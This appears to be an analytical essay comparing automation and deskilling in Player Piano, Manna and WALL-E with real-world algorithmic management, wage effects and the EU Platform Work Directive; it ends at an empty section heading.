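A computer called EPICAC XIV decides how many shafts the lathes should make. It fills 31 chambers of the Carlsbad Caverns and sets the output and price of everything from refrigerators to rubber heels. *Sensational Implications*, Morse's critical essay on the novel, identifies the computer's model as ENIAC, a thirty-ton machine with 18,000 vacuum tubes that the University of Pennsylvania demonstrated in February 1946. The first EPICAC planned the war because it could weigh more considerations than any general. Engineers kept adding to it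 during the war and afterwards, until the original machine was "little more than an appendix or tonsil" of the whole. No one in the novel votes on whether a computer should plan the peacetime economy. The President, a former television star, reads a speech in EPICAC XIV's honour that somebody else wrote. A diplomat in the audience, Ewing Halyard, realises that politics and government now have little to do with each other.

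EPICAC also determines how many engineers, managers and civil servants the country needs, and what I.Q. and aptitude scores will separate them from everyone else. Nearly everybody with a responsible post has a doctorate, even Paul's secretary. Personnel machines then match people to vacancies with no discretion. Moore (2019), in *The Price of Mechanization*, quotes a passage in which a displaced man cannot get a post because the Works already has its one permitted lubrication engineer. Bud Calhoun, a brilliant gadgeteer who manages Ilium's petroleum terminal, designs a device that can do his job and loses the job to it. Records show that Halyard himself never met the physical-education requirement for his degree. He fails the make-up examination, and the State Department's machines start fraud proceedings over the salary he has drawn.

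Anyone who can't support himself by doing a job better than a machine must join either the Army, which doesn't trust its soldiers with firearms until they are overseas, or the Reconstruction and Reclamation Corps, whose members call themselves the Reeks and Wrecks. Paul finds about forty of them blocking the bridge while one man pats tar into a hole two feet across. A foreign visitor, the Shah of Bratpuhr, asks who owns these slaves. The corps members are not poor. The government taxes the machines to pay them, and Halyard says the average man's standard of living has risen immensely, a claim nothing in the novel contradicts. In a 1973 interview, quoted in Electric Literature's *How Kurt Vonnegut Predicted the Automation Crisis* (2019), Vonnegut said that automation "was too bad for the human beings who got their dignity from their jobs".

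Automation does not always succeed in the novel. Paul, Finnerty and Shepherd once designed a fully automatic saloon, with conveyor belts, germicidal lamps and seats shaped by an anthropologist. Crowds queued on the first day, but within a week a busy day meant five customers. A dim, dirty Victorian bar with a human bartender opened nearby and did well at once. The automatic saloon was better by any measure that EPICAC might use, so customers must have wanted something that its designers had not measured.

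Moore argues that Vonnegut is criticising the social order behind the machines, in which talk of efficiency disguises a concentration of power in a few organisations. Much in the novel supports this, including the laws against sabotage and the committee of industrialists who coordinate production. Replacing workers with a recorded lathe does not require making them live across a river or denying them a say in what it makes.

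### The General Electric lathe and the system that beat it

Vonnegut had seen such a lathe, or something like it. From 1947 to 1950 he worked in public relations for General Electric in Schenectady, New York, writing up its scientists' plans. According to Portside's *Kurt Vonnegut Warned Us About the Dangers of Automation*, an essay by the anthropologist David Price, the company privately showed him a prototype that recorded a machinist's movements and used the recording to mass-produce rotor blades for gas turbines. His superiors told him to keep it quiet. Some managers and engineers confided that they were uneasy about it, but none of them objected publicly. Vonnegut later recalled that their unease had inspired the novel.

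In an interview that Morse quotes, Vonnegut remembered the machine as a milling machine that ran on punched cards and did as good a job as most machinists. The novel instead describes record-playback, in which a machinist makes the first part by hand while a device records the tool's movements. Punched cards were used in numerical control, in which a programmer works out the tool's path from a drawing and encodes it as numbers on cards or tape, so no machinist has to make the part first. Vonnegut may have seen both systems, or he may have confused them in memory.

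Industry chose numerical control. According to Price, this was because record-playback suited small, urgent jobs but needed a skilled worker to produce the master copy. The historian David Noble argues in *Forces of Production* (1984) that this need was a large part of why managers turned against it. Record-playback left the knowledge of how to make a part with the machinists, who could work slowly or go on strike, while numerical control moved that knowledge into an office. For Noble, power over the workforce counted for at least as much as efficiency. The US Air Force, which wanted complicated parts for aircraft, paid for much of the early development at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Noble's case is weaker for aircraft than for ordinary parts like Rudy's motor shaft, because numbers can describe curved surfaces that no machinist could cut accurately by hand.

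Noble's history also shows that Vonnegut's plot depends on a convenient detail, which is that Ilium goes on making the same shaft for years. This lets Rudy give away his trade in one afternoon. A factory whose products changed would have had to keep asking him back, and after a few visits he might have asked for more than a beer in return.

Price sees an eerie parallel between these tapes and today's AI programs, which imitate people's words, arguments and brushstrokes. Both begin with work that people have already done. But Rudy's tape can only make Rudy's shaft. An AI model that has learned from millions of people can produce things none of them made, so its owners have much less need to keep any particular person around.

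### Norbert Wiener and the three industrial revolutions

The novel takes its theory of automation from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Paul's secretary, typing a speech for him, admires his idea that the first industrial revolution devalued muscle work and the second devalued routine mental work. Paul tells her that Wiener said it all in the 1940s. She asks whether there will be a third. Paul supposes that it has already begun, with computers such as EPICAC that devalue human thinking in specialised fields, and he hopes not to live to see machines devalue the last of the real brainwork.

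Wiener had put the danger more bluntly than any of Vonnegut's characters. Morse quotes *Cybernetics* (1948), in which Wiener foresees a time when a person of average ability or less "has nothing to sell that it is worth anyone's money to buy". Morse also cites the critic David Hughes, who thinks Vonnegut relied more on *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Wiener's version of his ideas for general readers.

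Wiener did not welcome the tribute, and when the novel came out he complained that it used real scientists' names. One of its rebels is a Professor von Neumann, and John von Neumann was a living mathematician and computer pioneer. Vonnegut replied that he had meant the book as an indictment of the way science was being run. The two men must have largely agreed about the danger, since in 1949 Wiener had written to Walter Reuther, head of the car workers' union, to warn him that automatic factories were coming.

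### The revolt and the Orange-O machine

Paul grows sick of his career and drifts into the Ghost Shirt Society, a secret movement against the machines named after the Native Americans of the 1890 Ghost Dance, who believed that their shirts would stop bullets. The society's leaders use him as a figurehead. At his trial for treason, he argues on national television that the people have the right to take back the power they once willingly gave to the machines. The court's lie detector registers this as true, but it registers only a half-truth when he claims that he acted purely for the good of the American people. He has to admit that hatred of his father, who ran the nation's industry, was part of his motive. Then a mob of social club and lodge members in fancy dress breaks down the courthouse door with a telephone pole and carries him off.

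The leaders of the revolt plan for their followers to seize about a dozen places in Ilium with little damage, after which people will gradually replace the automatic controls. But within hours, the crowd has blown up the sewage plant and set fire to the museum. Two drunks leave to smash the automatic bakery, although Paul tells them that the town will need it. Someone breaks Paul's arm with a rock while he is pleading for the power station to be spared. One man walks round the town with a shotgun, shooting only traffic safety boxes. Elsewhere, the revolt succeeds only in Salt Lake City and Oakland, and only briefly. The men who set out to destroy EPICAC never reach it after trying to pour nitroglycerine into Coke bottles.

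The authorities tell Ilium to surrender its leaders within six hours or spend six months under blockade. Touring the wreckage at sunrise, the four leaders decide the crowd was right after all. They plan to use the six months to show how happily people can live with almost no machines, heating water over wood fires and reading books instead of watching television.

At the railway station they find people crowding round a drinks machine. It sells Orange-O, which nobody in the country can stomach except the national director of industry, who holds Paul's late father's old post. Bud Calhoun is behind the machine, mending it with help from a man who once fixed Paul's car using the sweatband of his hat. The cup fills, and the crowd is overjoyed. A woman points out that the light behind the sign isn't working, so they fix it with wire from a broken shoeshine machine. The first man to be served goes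 straight to the back of the queue for another cup. Bud moves on to the ticket machine. Outside, a teenager with a box of salvaged parts is looking for a small motor to build a gadget that plays the drums.

Nobody liked the drink Vonnegut chose, so thirst can't explain the excitement. Paul remembers the man from the roadside as desperately unhappy. Now the man is proud and smiling because he is busy doing what he does best, "replacing men like himself with machines". The old system supplied people with products but left them without the work of making them. For one morning after the revolt, they can mend a town full of broken machines with nobody to stop them, but once a machine runs again, it no longer needs the people who mended it.

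The leaders have the same weakness. A few hours earlier, Paul and Finnerty had sat drinking outside the ruins of Building 58 and remembered how exciting it was to record Rudy Hertz. Finnerty thought he had never been happier, and said he had been too absorbed to notice anything else. Not all factory work has this appeal. Paul recalls women who watched the cable-braiding machines and kept staring at them long after their shift had ended, and nobody in the novel wants those jobs back. People miss the chance to solve a problem with their own skill, and in a country full of machines that usually means building or repairing one.

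Dependence therefore works differently in Ilium than in Forster's world, where people die because nobody understands the Machine. Bud and his friend understand machines well and lack only the occasion to use their skill, so their dependence involves much less deskilling than the story of Rudy's tape would suggest. The novel is also a reply to Butler's demand that people destroy every machine at once, since the people of Ilium come close to doing that and start rebuilding almost immediately.

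Morse judges Bud more harshly, reading the repair as a failure to tell means from ends. In his view, Bud becomes the machine's slave because he preserves one particular machine when he should be preserving the knowledge of how to make it. But Bud plainly has that knowledge already. He enjoys using it, and he might have been just as happy repairing a pump.

Paul, too, draws a larger conclusion than the scene supports. He thinks the people of Ilium are "eager to recreate the same old nightmare", but they have only rebuilt a drinks machine. The nightmare also required a computer to set quotas for people and a police force to protect the factories, and nobody at the station is rebuilding those. The scene shows convincingly why people would start automating again. As Moore argues, whether they would end up with the Reeks and Wrecks again depends on who owned the machines and who decided what to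 do with the people they replaced.

### The forecast and the labour market

In August 1952, a reviewer in *The New York Times* called Vonnegut a sharp-eyed satirist, whether or not he was a trustworthy prophet. The first edition of *Player Piano* sold fewer than a third of its 7,600 copies, and Vonnegut claimed that most of those sold in Schenectady. More than 248,000 copies of a 1954 paperback, retitled *Utopia 14* and given a lurid cover, reached the shops.

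The Wilson Quarterly's *Technology's Revenge* observes that for twenty years the novel's predictions seemed completely wrong. Between the war and the early 1970s, the rich economies were extraordinarily good at creating well-paid jobs for people of average skill and education, the kind Vonnegut expected machines to destroy. Most economists had always thought such fears were nonsense, and they took this as confirmation.

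The mistake comes partly from EPICAC's job, which is to calculate how many refrigerators the economy can absorb and order that number. With output fixed, a machine that saves labour can only reduce the number of workers. In the real postwar economy, cheaper production lowered prices and raised wages. People bought more refrigerators, and then spent money on things that hardly anyone had bought before, all of which took workers to make, sell and repair. Demand can't grow this way in Vonnegut's world, because a committee and a computer have fixed the list of things worth making.

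Vonnegut's predictions have held up better since then. Employment in American manufacturing peaked in 1979 at more than 19 million and had fallen below 12 million by 2010, though foreign competition contributed to the decline as well as automation. Most people found work in services, and no government had to create a Reconstruction and Reclamation Corps. Price's essay discusses the anthropologist David Graeber's suggestion that pointless work spread anyway, in the form of assessments and paperwork. If Graeber was right, Vonnegut foresaw the make-work but imagined it as forty men with a shovel on a bridge rather than as office work.

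By 2019, forecasts of mass unemployment were respectable again. Electric Literature cites a survey of studies by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, in which the share of jobs at risk from automation ranged from 14 to 54 per cent. The width of that range mostly reflects disagreement between methods. A job counts as at risk if a machine might be able to do it, but that doesn't mean the job will disappear. In Player Piano, for example, the Victorian bar in Homestead still has a human bartender, although a machine can do the work.

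The postwar boom is therefore good evidence against half of Vonnegut's forecast. It shows that machines can take over much muscle and routine work while new jobs appear for the people they replace. But those new jobs relied largely on people doing things that machines couldn't, so the boom could not test what would happen in the third revolution, the one Paul hoped not to see, when machines would take over the thinking as well. Price, writing after the release of ChatGPT, expects that revolution to reach computer programmers and fast-food workers alike. Vonnegut paid less attention to workers who keep their jobs and take their orders from a machine, which is where Marshall Brain's *Manna* starts.

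## Manna (2003) and the software that manages workers

Marshall Brain, the founder of HowStuffWorks and a long-time advocate of a basic income, published *Manna* online in 2003. It follows its narrator, Jake, from a job in a hamburger restaurant to a welfare dormitory and then to a new society in Australia. The software in *Manna* decides what workers do next but leaves the physical work to them, whereas the engineers in *Player Piano* tape a machinist's movements so that they can automate his work.

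### Managers go first

In Brain's *Manna*, the Burger-G chain has an ordinary business problem. Some of its restaurants are badly run, and customers who find one dirty restaurant avoid the whole chain. In the first chapter as it stood in August 2003, which a reader copied into a forum thread called *robotic doom?* (2003), the managers are at fault. Crew members will wipe a table if someone tells them to, but a manager who is busy with a complaint forgets to tell them. So Burger-G commissions a program to give the crew instructions.

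Manna version 1.0 runs on a PC in the back corner of a restaurant in Cary, North Carolina, where 15-year-old Jake works. It uses customer counts from the cash registers to predict when the bins will fill up and the toilets will get dirty. The time clock shows who is at work, and customers can press help buttons to report a problem. The program keeps a list of hundreds of tasks and assigns them one at a time, in a synthetic voice, through each employee's headset.

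The program also breaks each task into steps. To clean the restroom, Jane puts a warning cone outside the door and says "OK", props the door open and says "OK" again, then fetches the mop. Afterwards the program may send Lisa to check the mirrors. In the 2003 text, a beacon in the headset locates each worker to within about two inches. Anyone who stops on the way to a task can say "Customer" or "Spill" to be left alone for one minute.

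Jake finds this creepy for a day or so and then restful. Manna never shouts or flirts with the girls, and he can get through a shift without thinking. His father, an airline pilot, comes in for lunch and is appalled: "Good Lord, you are nothing but a piece of a robot." In the 2003 text, Jake finds this hypocritical, because his father earns $100,000 a year watching an autopilot fly the plane. Jake thinks that he at least gets something done for his $5.15 an hour.

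The crew's performance and customer satisfaction both nearly double. Burger-G dismisses more than 3,000 managers and assistant managers, which saves it nearly $100 million a year, and tighter staffing and busier crews save another $150 million. Other chains then install Manna because they have to compete, though no one intends to put the country under software management. The argument about gradual disempowerment relies on the same competitive pressure.

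At this stage, the deskilling mostly affects management. The managers knew how to run a busy restaurant, and once they are gone, nobody on the premises needs to know. Brain never shows what happens when the PC crashes on a Saturday night, though that kind of failure is central to Forster's story.

### Four versions and a shared record

From the start, Manna draws up work schedules and prints one for each employee to stick on the refrigerator. Brain then gives it more powers with each version. Version 2.0 can use telephones and email to remind people to turn up, find a replacement for anyone who doesn't, and call in extra staff when the restaurant is crowded.

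Version 3.0 of Manna can fire people. Jake's friend Steven Canis arrives late for the third time and works normally for half an hour. Then Manna sends him to the back of the store, where a security guard is holding three sheets of paper. Manna reads Canis the terms of his dismissal and makes him confirm each paragraph. Guards walk him to his car without speaking, while Manna tells him through his headset to look down and talk to no one. After that, people who have been late before and expect to be late again call in to resign.

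Manna version 4.0 can hire contractors. When the lines in the car park need repainting, Burger-G's program requests bids from other companies' software, queries hundreds of other Manna systems about each bidder, picks one and pays a deposit, all in less than ten seconds. Every Manna system also keeps detailed records of how punctual, quick and popular with customers each worker is, and companies freely trade these records over the same connections. Nobody will hire someone with a poor record, because nearly every company with minimum-wage jobs uses Manna or something like it.

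The blacklist makes Manna's milder features much harsher. Manna calls employees at home and asks, "Can you help?", meaning within ten minutes. They can refuse, but those who refuse too often are fired and blacklisted, so they say yes and can no longer rely on the schedule on the refrigerator. Version 4.0 also times each task. It tells a worker who takes 4 minutes 10 seconds over a restroom job that the industry average is 3 minutes 30, and it fires anyone who is consistently slow.

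Jake's friend Brian works in a giant discount store, where Manna has him walk six or eight miles a day along routes that never cross a colleague's. It also staggers breaks. Brian guesses that the program is cutting out conversation because it wastes time. Whatever the reason, fifty people in one building can share a grievance without ever discussing it.

Manna comes to manage about half of American workers and begins to spread into the professions. Hospitals divide heart surgery so that one person only opens chests and another only does the grafts, then train lower-paid technicians for each part. Deskilling could plausibly reach better-paid jobs this way, because it doesn't require a machine that can operate on a heart. The hospitals keep one fully trained surgeon on hand for emergencies, but Brain doesn't explain how that surgeon's successors would be trained.

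### Minimum wage or zero

Brain thinks the software's most surprising effect is on pay. Everyone in a headset earns the minimum wage, because the only choice is "minimum wage or zero".

Suppose an employer pays the larger of two amounts, the legal minimum and the best wage the worker could get elsewhere:

pay = max(legal minimum, best alternative)

If the legal minimum wage is $5.15 an hour and the restaurant across the road would hire a reliable worker at $9, Burger-G has to pay her $9 to keep her. If a blacklist then stops every other employer from hiring her, she has no other job to go to, and her pay falls to $5.15. That is a 43 per cent cut for cleaning the same restrooms at the same speed.

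She also has more to fear from being fired. When she earned $9 an hour and could walk across the road to another $9 job, dismissal cost her very little. Now it would cost her everything she earns, which is $154.50 a week if she works 30 hours. Economists have long argued that some firms pay more than the going rate so that workers have something to lose, but a blacklist gives an employer the same obedience for less money.

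The example slightly overstates the blacklist's role, though, because the blacklist explains why people obey better than it explains why they are poor. A worker with a clean record is not on it, so it can't stop her from taking the $9 job today. In the novella, nobody has any reason to offer $9, because crowds of people are unemployed and the software supplies so much of the skill that a newcomer needs only ten minutes of training. Without those conditions, shared records might even push wages up, since a rival employer could look up the best workers and bid for them.

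A higher minimum wage would raise everyone's pay in this example, but only up to the cost of replacing them with machines. If a robot can clean for $3 an hour, no employer will pay a person $5.15 to do it, so the worker will earn nothing.

### Computer vision and the terrafoam dormitories

In Brain's future, robots already have legs, fingers and planning software, but they are delayed because they cannot see well enough to find a light switch. A university team links 1,000 video game consoles to show that machine vision is possible. A few years later, a chip company sells a vision module for $8,000, which is less than a full-time worker earns in a year, even at $5.15 an hour.

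Within a year, hundreds of manufacturers are showing robots that cook, clean, paint and drive. Within two years, Burger-G is testing a fully robotic restaurant at the Cary branch where it first installed Manna. The program needs few changes because it already gives instructions in tiny steps, which robots can follow as well as teenagers can.

By this point in the story, the airlines have stopped using human pilots because two pilots working for terrorists flew their planes into an arena and a political convention. Jake's father, who was a pilot, saw at once what Manna might do to other people's jobs, but his own profession disappeared before theirs did.

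Jake becomes a teacher and then an administrator, so he keeps his job longer than most people, but one Friday afternoon Manna dismisses him too. Brain makes the scene almost courteous. The network's records show that Jake's bank account is nearly empty, he leases almost everything he has, and no one has offered him a room. Two robots meet him outside the building, ask three questions whose answers are already on file, and put him on a bus.

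The bus takes him to a dormitory made of terrafoam, a cheap building material of foamed and fired clay. Each dormitory is a brown, windowless cube, 417 feet on every side. It once held 76,800 people, and the government is doubling that with bunk beds. Robots serve acceptable food in fifteen-minute shifts. Residents can walk outside until they come near an invisible boundary, where robots politely turn them back, citing blasting, flash floods or a rabid dog. The robots inject anyone who keeps going.

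Jake can't feed himself because other people own the land and the robots. His dependence has little to do with lost ability, since he has a master's degree and could probably learn to grow vegetables, as he later does. Cameras and microphones cover public spaces, and the police jail anyone who even discusses a protest. Understanding Manna would not get anybody out of terrafoam housing, whereas people in Forster's story could save themselves if they understood the Machine.

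Jake's roommate, Burt, points out that Jake grew up with a swimming pool and never thought about the billions of people living on a dollar or two a day. Burt says the rich now think about the people in terrafoam about as rarely. His explanation doesn't require the rich to be malicious, and it suggests that Jake became outraged by this kind of indifference only once it affected him.

### The Australia Project

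Two well-dressed women, Linda and Cynthia, appear in Jake's room with a catalogue. Years earlier, his father had bought two shares in a company called 4GC. Its founder, Eric Renson, sold a billion shares at $1,000 each and used the trillion dollars to buy land in the Australian outback and enough mines and factories to make a billion people self-sufficient. The rest of Australia joins later. Robots do the work and recycle everything. Each resident gets 1,000 credits a week, and an outfit costs 6. At his orientation in the sixth chapter, Jake learns that life there is like a luxury cruise that lasts a lifetime.

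Residents agree to nine principles, one of which is "Nothing is anonymous". If someone walks to the park, the system logs the route and records any neighbour who looks it up.

It also reaches further into the body than Manna did. Robot surgeons replace three vertebrae in the neck with a computer called Vertebrane, which sits between the brain and the rest of the body. Its attractions include playing a film inside someone's head, translating a phone call as the other person speaks, and putting the body through an hour of hard exercise while its owner reads a book. Vertebrane also records everything its owner senses and does. Robot referees watch these recordings as they come in, and if a man runs at someone with a raised bat, a referee disconnects his brain from his muscles and takes control of his body.

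Linda insists that Vertebrane is nothing like Manna, because Manna gave orders and "You are always in control of Vertebrane", but a few minutes later she describes the referees.

In *Review of Marshall Brain, "Manna"*, Widerquist (2014) recommends the book to supporters of a basic income, mostly for its warning about America. He doubts that every reader will find Australia utopian. The characters willingly give a centralised computer system great power over their lives and bodies in exchange for security, and he says the book ignores the fear that someone will misuse that power.

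That is a little unfair, since Brain does have Jake ask what would stop someone from taking over the system and turning everyone into zombies. Linda, who says she is no engineer, answers that the system learns instead of running programs, weighs what it learns as a conscious mind does, and has a stricter moral code than most people. This is a poor answer, because people learn that way too, and propagandists still mislead them. If she is right, the system could also reject an instruction from the citizens that it judged to be wrong, and nobody in the book explains how the citizens would overrule it.

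The Australia Project changes who owns the system but makes people more dependent on it. Robots grow nearly everyone's food, and people move their own arms through a computer. Australia fails Butler's test of whether a society could still switch off its machines more badly than America does.

The change of ownership still matters greatly. In terrafoam, people get whatever the owners choose to give them. In Australia, everyone has an equal share and, according to Linda, helps make the rules, so no small group can easily decide to stop feeding the rest. The robots are equally capable in both countries, which supports Brain's view that ownership rather than technology caused the misery.

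But only equal ownership and voting protect the Australians. Brain's America has elections too, though only candidates backed by the rich can get on the ballot. If Australian politics became like that, people with referees in their spines would be even less able to resist than the residents of terrafoam.

The project also does nothing for anyone without a share. Jake escapes because his father spent $2,000 on two shares. Jake gives the second to Burt, but the tens of millions of other people in the dormitories can't join unless someone bought a share for them.

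Burt uses his freedom to live entirely in virtual space while Vertebrane feeds, washes and exercises his body. Jake, the narrator, settles in a village modelled on colonial Williamsburg, where he grows food, makes pots and builds a house by hand. He often leaves the implant in a mode that lets signals pass through unchanged. This is an odd ending for a story that promotes automation, because Jake is happiest doing work that the robots could do for him. He resembles the crowd mending the Orange-O machine in *Player Piano*, but unlike them, he makes pots that nobody needs.

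### Headsets, stopwatches and deactivated drivers

In *Working with Machines*, published twelve years after *Manna*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2015) gave the story's central idea the name "algorithmic management". They interviewed 21 Uber and Lyft drivers and 12 passengers, and read drivers' online forums. The companies' software assigned rides, showed drivers where fares were high, and tracked their ratings, so a few managers in each city could oversee hundreds or thousands of drivers.

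The practice has since spread well beyond ride-hailing. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reports an employer survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. According to a later OECD brief, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, 90 per cent of managers in the United States said their firms had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79 per cent across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40 per cent in Japan.

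These numbers exaggerate the resemblance to *Manna* because the definition is broad enough to include programs that draw up shifts and programs that collect data about workers without processing it. The brief attributes the high totals to this breadth. The survey is better evidence about particular tools than about how many people are managed by software like Manna.

Software that gives instructions is common. In the four European countries, an average of 69 per cent of firms had some tool for this, a category that includes scheduling and assigning clients as well as telling people how to do a task. Some restaurant software is closer to Manna. Live Science's *It Has Come to This* describes Hyperactive Bob, a system that used touch screens to tell staff how much of each food to cook, and calls it "frighteningly close to Manna". In February 2026, Burger King said it was testing a voice assistant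 called Patty in employees' headsets at about 500 American restaurants. Staff can ask it how to prepare an item, it warns managers when stock is low, and it can detect whether people say "please" and "thank you" to customers. Brain's first chapter has similar details, including the headset, the full ketchup container and the reminder to greet the guests. The main difference is that Patty's users ask most of the questions instead of mostly saying "OK", as Manna's users do.

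Uber and Lyft gave far fewer instructions of this kind. They offered a driver a ride, allowed 15 seconds to accept it, and recorded how often the driver accepted. One driver told Lee and colleagues that the map was zoomed in so far that people who didn't know the area couldn't tell in time whether they wanted to go there. Stark and Vanden Broeck argue in *Principles of Algorithmic Management* that this differs from Frederick Taylor's scientific management, the early twentieth-century movement that treated workers as programmable machines. On their account, platforms draw in people and assets outside the firm, including the customers who supply the ratings. Manna's scripts and target times fit Taylor's approach.

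Warehouses resemble the story most in how they time work. The OECD survey lists work speed among the things firms monitor, and *Algorithmic Management*, a research review published by the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, lists more intense work, deskilling and insecurity among the known risks. In one study it discusses, warehouse managers encouraged or disciplined workers when an algorithm prompted them to. Another study found that management at Amazon consisted of carrying out decisions based on data analytics.

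Those managers are still there, though, which is a large difference from Burger-G. The review describes most existing systems as "conditional", meaning that a human manager is supposed to step in when the software prompts one. Even food delivery companies have supervisors and team leaders. Managers in the OECD survey said the tools had increased their need for analytical skills and, less often, for social skills such as resolving conflicts. A survey of managers leaves out those who lost their jobs.

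Automated dismissal exists, but employers use it less than other features. Uber and Lyft could review or immediately deactivate drivers whose ratings or acceptance rates were too low. In the six countries the OECD studied, only 14 per cent of firms had tools for penalising poor performance, compared with 23 per cent for rewarding good performance. In Manna, Steven Canis is read three pages of terms and has a rule he can point to. Workers under these real systems are not read such terms, and 27 per cent of the managers who used such tools said they could not follow the logic of the software's decisions, while 28 per cent said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong one.

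Manna's shared records have the weakest real-world counterpart, and the closest is in hiring. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Manager in the Machine* (2026) cites a Stanford study of 4 million job applications to 156 employers, all screened by one company's algorithm. The study found clear racial disparities and a "systemic rejection" rate of 10 per cent, which measures how often the same people are rejected everywhere they apply. The employers did not need to exchange files because they all used the same algorithm. Some of those applicants would have failed everywhere even if each employer had judged them separately, so the 10 per cent overstates the effect of sharing an algorithm. This also differs from a blacklist because applicants can be rejected everywhere without having done anything wrong at work.

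### Contractors and the European rules

Brain did not foresee how companies would avoid the minimum wage. Manna's workers are employees, so the law entitles them to it. Uber and Lyft treated the drivers in the 2015 study as independent contractors. The drivers could choose their hours but had no guaranteed hourly minimum apart from occasional promotions. In the wage example, this is equivalent to setting the legal minimum at zero, so only the worker's best alternative keeps pay from falling.

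The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, regulates software that manages platform workers. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone's work, national law must presume that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and workers are entitled to an explanation and a review. Platforms may not process data about workers' emotional states or private conversations. Workers can also take their ratings elsewhere and decide who sees them, which is nearly the opposite of Manna's trade in workers' records.

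Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, so there is hardly any evidence yet about what it will change. The directive covers only digital labour platforms, so if a European hamburger chain gave its own employees headsets, only general employment and data protection law would apply. The OECD describes an active debate in Europe about wider rules on algorithmic management, and a patchwork of agency enforcement and state and local rules in the United States.

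### What Brain got wrong

The text on Brain's website no longer gives years, but an older copy does. Manna starts in Cary on 17 May 2010 and reaches nearly every large employer of minimum-wage workers by about 2014. Human pilots are gone by 2015. The vision module goes on sale in 2023, and by 2030 most large retailers are replacing their staff with robots as fast as they can. The terrafoam chapters take place around 2050.

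The early dates were badly wrong for the industries Brain chose, since airliners still have pilots and hamburger restaurants still have managers. They were much more accurate for ride-hailing, which he didn't mention. By the time of the 2015 study, Uber and Lyft operated in more than 100 cities, and software did much of what a dispatcher and a supervisor used to do.

Brain also misjudged what would hold the robots back. He treated vision as the only missing part and called robotic hands with fine motor control easy to make. Computers became good at recognising images roughly when he expected, but cheap robots that could scrub a toilet did not follow within two years, because handling wet, soft and awkwardly placed objects was also a hard problem.

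Marshall Brain's largest mistake was to imagine that workers would hardly resist. Early readers noticed this in a 2003 forum thread, where one predicted that people would always find a way to goof off and another said they could ignore the program. Workers could ignore version 1.0, but they couldn't ignore version 3.0 for long, because it can fire them.

Real workers have been more inventive. Drivers in the 2015 study switched off the app to avoid being sent to areas they disliked, and stayed in residential districts in the evening to pick up people going to bars rather than drunk people leaving them. They turned down requests that made no sense to them by letting the 15 seconds run out. They also compared notes in online forums, which Brian, alone in his aisle, could not do. But 19 of the 21 drivers worked part time, and some drove partly for fun, so they could afford to refuse a ride much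 more easily than someone with no other income. Their tricks gave them some control over which rides they took but did not change the companies' rules.

Organised workers have brought about more change. In France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Spain, firms that had not adopted software that manages workers gave staff resistance as their second most common reason, after cost. The Weizenbaum Institute's review cites cases in German logistics, Belgian warehouses, a US call centre and Canadian aluminium plants in which works councils or strong unions influenced how employers used the software. In other cases it cites, works councils achieved little because few workers belonged to a union.

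One study in the review, by Krzywdzinski and colleagues, compares the effects of introducing wearable devices that guide workers through their tasks. In labour-intensive workplaces where workers had little bargaining power, the devices led to staff cuts, standardised tasks and fewer decisions for workers, much as at Burger-G. Where workers had strong bargaining power, the same standardisation made the work less intense.

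## WALL-E (2008): passengers who have forgotten Earth

In Pixar's *WALL-E*, robots have done all the work for 700 years and only the captain has had a job, so the passengers have no boss to resist. The film is mainly a love story between two robots that hardly speak. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *WALL-E*, this sounds implausibly avant-garde for a children's film, but it won an Oscar, a Hugo and a Nebula. It cost $180 million and took more than $530 million at the box office.

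### A five-year cruise

By the start of the twenty-second century, a corporation called Buy n Large owns every company and government in the world, and its customers have covered the planet in rubbish. Typeset in the Future's *WALL·E*, a close study of the film's lettering and design, traces the company to a merger between a frozen yogurt manufacturer and a maker of suits for large men. In 2105 the company sends people into space on luxury liners and leaves an army of small robots called WALL-Es to clean up. Advertisements for its flagship, the Axiom, promise a five-year cruise with hover chairs that let even Grandma join the fun without walking.

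The clean-up fails, and by 2805 all but one of the WALL-Es have broken down. The last one repairs himself with their parts. He finds a seedling inside an old refrigerator and gives it to EVE, a probe robot sent to look for plant life. She stores it and shuts down until a rocket collects her. WALL-E, who has fallen in love with her, clings to the outside of the rocket as it travels to the Axiom.

The first passengers agreed only to a five-year holiday. Letting others cook and carry for that long does little lasting harm, and the chairs were first meant to help people who found walking hard. The arrangement became dangerous because it never ended, even after the people who had chosen it died.

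The software entrepreneur Armon Dadgar, writing for GeekWire in 2026, uses the film as shorthand for an economy of delivery apps, betting apps and AI companions, in which people willingly give up everything, including their free will, for comfort. The film's passengers had no other life to give up, because they have known only the ship, though the description may fit their ancestors in 2105.

### Life on the Axiom

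WALL-E first sees the passengers when he nearly collides with one in a corridor. The passenger, a large, soft man in a red jumpsuit, is lying back in a hover chair that steers itself along a lit line on the floor. He is using a screen floating in front of his face to discuss the day's plans with a friend, and neither has noticed that their chairs are side by side.

None of the passengers walk, and when one called John leans too far out of his chair to hand WALL-E an empty cup, he falls and can't get up. Robots arrive, divert the traffic around him and tell him to stay still until help comes, while the other passengers glide past without looking. Even the captain doesn't know that the ship has a jogging track.

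The passengers still make choices, but only small ones. Every meal comes in a cup. When the ship's computer announces that blue is the new red, passengers press a button to turn their jumpsuits blue. In the nursery, a robot teaches toddlers that B is for Buy n Large, "your very best friend".

Another passenger, Mary, is complaining on her screen about her virtual dates when WALL-E accidentally breaks the screen. She looks around for the first time and discovers that the ship has a pool. Later she switches off John's screen to show him WALL-E and EVE flying past the window, and her hand touches his. Booker Horror's *WALL-E (2008, Directed by Andrew Stanton)* concludes that these people have lost much of their humanity as well as the ability to walk. But John and Mary's curiosity and friendliness return within seconds of losing their screens, which suggests that the ship suppressed these qualities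 rather than destroying them.

Captain McCrea has more to do than anyone else on the ship, but not much, and he has never chosen where it goes. Robots wash and dress him, and his bed folds into a chair that carries him to the bridge. He asks about the reactor, the passenger count, the laundry and the acidity of the jacuzzi, and the computer answers "unchanged" to each. At half past twelve he realizes he has missed the morning announcements, which he calls the one thing he gets to do on the ship, so he turns a dial that runs the artificial sun back to dawn. Lunch cups become breakfast cups all over the deck, and he wishes the thousands of passengers good morning on day 255,642 of their five-year cruise.

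### The order that AUTO obeys

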